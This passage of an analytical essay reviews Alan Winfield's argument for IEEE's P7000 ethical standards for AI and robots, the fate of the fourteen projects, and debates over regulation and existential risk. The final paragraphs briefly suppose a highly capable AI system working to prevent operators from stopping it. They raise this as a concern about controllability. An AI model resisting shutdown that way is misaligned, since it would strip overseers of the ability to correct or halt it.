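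None of this work settles whether the levels are as objective as they are meant to be. Having several assessors score the same product independently would help test this. They might disagree even at level 1 for users, where a manual has to set out how a robot behaves "in different circumstances", because they could reasonably differ over how many circumstances are enough.

Winfield and colleagues recognised that it was hard to write definitions both general enough for every autonomous system and precise enough for a yes-or-no answer. They hoped others would develop more exact versions, numbered 7001.1, 7001.2 and so on, for particular fields such as driverless cars and healthcare. They counted the appearance of such versions, and the standard's use on real systems, as signs of success.

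## Winfield's case for ethical standards and how it has fared

Winfield argues that ethical principles change little until standards turn them into work that designers have to do and assessors can check. He made this argument most fully in his 2019 *Nature Electronics* article, when all fourteen projects of the P7000 series were still in draft. IEEE has since published nine of them as standards, so his predictions can now be compared with the record.

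### The argument

Winfield starts from the idea that every standard embodies a principle, often an ethical one. ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, is based on the principle that products should do no harm. ISO 9001, on quality management, reflects a belief that shared good practice improves quality, and the Wi-Fi standard reflects the benefits of devices that work together. Winfield therefore calls all standards implicit ethical standards, and reserves "explicit" for those that address a stated ethical concern, such as BS 8611 and the P7000 series.

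This step is loose, because on such a broad reading even a standard for screw threads is ethical. But his case depends little on it and much more on his next claim, that "principles are not practice". By December 2017 he had counted ten sets of principles for robots and AI, seven of them published that year. They largely agreed that systems should do no harm, respect human rights, be transparent, and leave responsibility with people, so another list would have added little. Anyone can endorse transparency as a principle, but to write P7001, his working group had to decide what a manufacturer must provide, for whom, and how an assessor would check it.

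Winfield and Joanna Bryson wrote about standardising ethical design in a 2017 article for IEEE's magazine *Computer*. In *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence*, Winfield and Jirotka (2018) described how ethical principles lead to standards, and standards to regulation. They admitted that this simplifies a process with many other influences. They wrote that standards "sometimes need teeth", meaning regulation that requires makers to get their systems certified. Their model was aviation, where people trust airliners partly because certification is tough and accident investigations are public. They suggested a similar regulator for driverless cars.

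They also did not expect standards to be enough without changes inside companies. They wanted companies to adopt a code of conduct, protect staff who raise concerns, train everyone in ethics, assess the ethical risks of every new product and publish how they do all this. They wanted senior managers to be sincere about these commitments too, but conceded that sincerity was hard to prove.

In notes for a May 2019 meeting of the World Economic Forum's AI council, Winfield called the gap between principles and practice the biggest governance issue in AI. At least 22 sets of principles had appeared since January 2017, including some from Google, IBM, Microsoft and Intel, but he found little evidence that they had made a difference inside those companies. He thought this justified the accusation of "ethics-washing". By June 2019 he had also given evidence in Parliament several times.

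In 2019 there was no finished P7000 standard to comply with, so Winfield's claim that standards would do better than principles was a forecast.

### What became of the fourteen projects

The table shows the status of the projects on Winfield's 2019 list according to IEEE's records, most of which date from January to August 2026. The year in a standard's number is the year IEEE approved it.

| Project | Subject | Status |
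|---|---|---|
| P7000 | Addressing ethical concerns during system design | Published as IEEE 7000-2021 |
| P7001 | Transparency | Published as IEEE 7001-2021 |
| P7002 | Data privacy | Published as IEEE 7002-2022 |
| P7003 | Algorithmic bias | Published as IEEE 7003-2024 |
| P7004 | Child and student data | In draft |
| P7005 | Employers' use of staff data | Published as IEEE 7005-2021 |
| P7006 | AI agents that manage personal data | Missing from IEEE's current list |
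| P7007 | Formal vocabulary for ethically driven robots | Published as IEEE 7007-2021 |
| P7008 | Nudging by robots and AI | In draft |
| P7009 | Fail-safe design | Published as IEEE 7009-2024 |
| P7010 | Effects on human well-being | Published as IEEE 7010-2020, a recommended practice |
| P7011 | Rating the trustworthiness of news sources | In draft |
| P7012 | Machine-readable privacy terms | Published as IEEE 7012-2025 |
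| P7013 | Automated facial analysis | Withdrawn by January 2020 |

Nine out of fourteen is a respectable result for volunteers, but some of the work has been very slow. IEEE authorised the nudging project in June 2017 and still listed it as active in August 2026. It covers systems that openly or covertly steer people's behaviour or emotions, and would require organisations to show evidence that they have taken steps to prevent harm. ISO/IEC has meanwhile reached a late draft of *Artificial intelligence* (2026), which offers definitions and guidelines on the same subject. Companies may therefore get this less demanding document before the IEEE standard.

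The facial analysis project, P7013, failed early. The Standards Committee of IEEE's Society on Social Implications of Technology (SSIT), which oversaw the project, discussed its authorisation, leadership and chances of progress, then dissolved the working group on a motion from John Havens (*IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 13 Minutes 19 December 2019*, 2019). Members still wanted work on the subject to continue, and *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 14 Notes 16 January 2020* (2020) records plans for a group to discuss a new project. IEEE later published a face recognition standard, IEEE 2945-2023, which it describes as covering architecture, function, performance and security, whereas P7013 had the word "inclusion" in its title.

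The project on personal data agents would have turned an idea in *Ethically Aligned Design*, that people should have software that decides who may use their data, into a technical standard. Its authorisation was due to expire at the end of 2021, according to IEEE's *Standard for Personal Data Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agent* (2017). Part of the idea is now covered by IEEE 7012, which IEEE (2026) published in January after eight years of work. On most websites, the company writes the terms and the visitor clicks "accept". Under IEEE 7012, the visitor's software presents the terms instead, chosen from a set of standard agreements kept by an independent, non-business body. The company's software accepts one of the agreements offered, and both sides keep a matching record in case of a dispute. The standard doesn't cover negotiation over the terms, and it can't make a company accept any of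 them.

IEEE has kept adding to the series. IEEE 7014-2024 covers systems that detect or imitate emotions, and a 2026 companion document, IEEE 7014.1, makes 29 recommendations about AI companions. Alexander Laffer, who contributed to IEEE 7014.1, thinks that labelling a companion as AI is often not enough, according to the University of Winchester's *Alex helps design ethical standards to protect public from negative relationships* (2026). He thinks the design itself should keep reminding users that the "partner" is synthetic and should limit overuse. These measures go further than the start-up announcement that earns the toy bear RoboTED level 1 for bystanders under IEEE 7001. But IEEE 7014.1 is a recommended practice, with no mandatory requirements.

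### Four ways to give voluntary standards force

In 2019 Winfield expected voluntary standards to gain force through licensing, market advantage, professional ethics and public procurement.

Licensing is the strongest of these. An authority can refuse to license a system until its maker shows that it complies with a standard, which makes the standard compulsory in practice. Winfield suggested this for standards on transparency and fail-safe design, both of which IEEE has now published. But a licence that only cited IEEE 7001 would require very little, so the authority would also have to specify the level of transparency it wanted for each group.

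The EU's AI Act gives standards a role close to the one Winfield had in mind. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. But European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the European Commission's request, and IEEE is not one of those bodies, so complying with IEEE 7001 does not bring the legal presumption.

IEEE standards can become European standards indirectly, since European bodies often adopt texts from ISO and its partner IEC. ISO and IEC adopted IEEE 7000 in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. But adoption alone does not connect a standard to the Act. For example, the ISO/IEC draft on nudging is already a draft European standard, but its catalogue entry lists no directive or regulation that it supports.

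Wi-Fi is an encouraging precedent for the idea that following a standard can bring a market advantage. Winfield and Jirotka pointed out that nobody has to use it in a new networked product, but that leaving it out would be commercially unwise. The comparison overstates the commercial case for ethical standards, because a buyer soon notices a laptop that cannot connect, whereas a care robot that keeps no log of its decisions works as well as one that does until somebody has to investigate an accident. Certificates could make the difference visible to buyers. IEEE's CertifAIEd programme, which examines transparency, accountability and bias, certifies products and gives credentials to people. IEEE calls the result credible evidence of responsible practice. Winfield's prediction of a market advantage also depends on whether buyers prefer certified products.

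Winfield also expected new codes of ethics from IEEE and from ACM, a professional society for computing, to encourage engineers to press their employers to adopt standards. He and Jirotka had a recent example of pressure from staff. In August 2018, Google employees protesting against a censored search engine for China asked the company's leaders to work with them on transparency and oversight. But they wanted a say in the company's decisions, which is different from asking it to adopt an outside standard.

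Public procurement has produced the most activity within IEEE. Governments can spread a standard through a whole supply chain without passing a law by making compliance a condition of their contracts. Winfield thought six of the projects would suit contracts where data or privacy were critical. IEEE has published four, on privacy, bias, employee data and privacy terms. The one on children's data is still in draft, and IEEE withdrew the one on facial analysis.

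IEEE has also written a standard, IEEE 3119-2025, that gives government bodies definitions and a procedure for procuring AI. Gisele Waters, who chaired its working group, reported a gap between enthusiasm for testing the draft and actual tests, and her group was still looking for a partner, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 59 Minutes 19 Oct 2023* (2023).

In 2024 IEEE-USA, the IEEE's American arm, suggested that a transparency specification under IEEE 7001 "may be considered" before developing or buying a system. That is mild wording from a body with good reason to promote the standard, and it falls well short of making the specification a contract condition.

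### Objections to governing by standards

Winfield's four routes are his answer to the complaint that companies can ignore a voluntary standard, but they strengthen another objection, that elected legislatures should make choices about values. Winfield called IEEE's decision to put human well-being first a "bold and political stance", because it treats AI as a means of improving people's lives and not only of economic growth. A standard's drafters can reply that they impose nothing on anyone while it is voluntary, but not once a government writes it into contracts "without explicit regulation", which Winfield and Jirotka saw as the strength of procurement.

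Winfield and Jirotka supported regulatory bodies that engage with citizens, and they cited a proposal for a "machine intelligence commission" to lead public debates and recommend new rules to Parliament. But they place standards before regulation, so a committee of volunteers may settle much of the content of the rules before a legislature considers them.

In *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, Agarwal and Nene (2025) put law in the first layer, where legislatures set the general requirements, and standards, including IEEE 7001, in the second, where standards bodies work out the details. Below these come agreed procedures for assessment, then tools and metrics, and finally certification. The objection about legislatures applies less to this order than to Winfield and Jirotka's, but it still applies in part, because working out the details also involves value judgments. The P7001 group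 made one when it decided that a manual was enough for the first level of transparency to users.

The framework also makes it easier to see what a standard omits. Agarwal and Nene distinguish stating a requirement from specifying the test that verifies it, and they found that AI governance often lacks agreed tests. IEEE 7001, for example, includes no check on a robot's explanations.

Industry may also dominate the drafting, because companies can pay staff to attend years of meetings. Under IEEE's individual method, experts formally represent only themselves, but they still have interests. The chair of the P7006 group, Katryna Dow, came from Meeco, a company that makes software for managing personal data. Someone in that position knows the subject well but also has a business in it. The wider ballot is a further check if critics of the industry have the time and money to take part.

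Standards bodies commonly sell their documents, and the price matters more for an ethical standard than for most others. IEEE 7001 is meant partly to serve the public, and people cannot judge a company's claim to comply with it unless they can read it. IEEE (2023) partly addressed this problem by announcing free access to selected standards on AI ethics and governance. IEEE 7012 is available free, and IEEE 7014 is free for personal use. A small company would still need staff and money to apply the standards.

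### Incident reporting and existential risk

Winfield still puts standards for people ahead of ethics for machines. In his June 2025 talk *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (Winfield, 2025), he described a robot he had built that predicts the results of its possible actions and steps in when a person is heading for danger. Other robots played the people. In the trial he showed, the robot rescued a single "human" every time. With two in danger at once, it often switched between them because it re-evaluated its choice every half second, and on one run both fell into a hole. He said there were still no ethical robots in real use, and that the ethics of the people who design and use robots was a far more pressing concern and was already leading to standards and policy. In March 2026 he discussed the development of such standards on Robohub's podcast *Robot Talk Episode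 148* (2026).

He has also become more involved in campaigning for legislation. In February 2025 he attended a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris, which had about 650 invited participants, and welcomed the strong consensus there for regulation supported by standards. The conference issued a statement with ten demands, including mandatory incident reporting, which Winfield had lobbied for. He was disappointed that the statement did not mention AI's energy use. IEEE now has a project, P7100, to standardise how developers measure AI's environmental effects.

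The case for compulsory reporting is practical. Winfield recommends a public database of AI incidents, but he thinks it shows only a small part of the harm because its volunteers depend on cases that reach the press. Airlines take reports of near misses very seriously, and he says there is good evidence that this improves safety. Agarwal and Nene found that most jurisdictions had no legal duty to report AI incidents and no standard way to classify them. A standard could supply the classification, but a law is needed to make companies report embarrassing accidents.

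Winfield told an audience in Swindon in June 2025 that AI itself posed no existential threat and that he feared "human stupidity" much more. He gave examples of people misusing AI or suffering from it: criminals who fake a kidnapped child's voice, lawyers who cite invented cases, and badly paid workers who screen violent content. He compared fears of a hostile superintelligence to old stories such as Frankenstein. The comparison may explain why these fears appeal to people, but it has no bearing on whether they are correct.

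He had given more substantial reasons in 2019, when he expected energy demands to limit progress towards human-level AI and thought the field lacked a general theory of intelligence. His favourite illustration is the 2016 match between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. He puts the machine's power at 50,000 watts and Lee's at about 1 watt. But his own figure for Lee, 170 kilocalories in two hours, works out at about 100 watts, which makes the ratio about 500 to 1. The energy demands are real, but AI has become far more capable since 2019 despite them, and without a general theory of intelligence. Both are reasons to expect human-level AI to come late, but they do not show that it would be safe.

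The physicist Max Tegmark takes the opposite view. As Winfield describes Tegmark's proposal, the United States and China would each adopt national safety standards that stop their own companies from building artificial general intelligence but let them go on developing "tool AI" with guaranteed safety. Winfield found Tegmark's promise of unprecedented prosperity from such tools rather optimistic. Tegmark also uses the word "standard" differently from Winfield. The P7000 standards set requirements or give advice for systems that somebody has decided to build, while Tegmark's would be state-enforced limits on what anyone may build.

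The series does not supply the controls Tegmark wants. A company could document a very powerful system thoroughly, score well on transparency and still be unable to control it. Winfield and Jirotka identified part of the technical problem in 2018. Engineers usually verify a system on the assumption that its behaviour will not change, so their results may not hold once the system learns something new.

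The fail-safe standard, IEEE 7009, comes closer to what Tegmark has in mind, as does P7009.1, a project on how to intervene when a system in operation behaves abnormally. Both could be useful for a delivery robot or a driverless car. With a much more capable system, operators would also need to recognise abnormal behaviour in time and be able to stop it, even if the system was working to prevent them.
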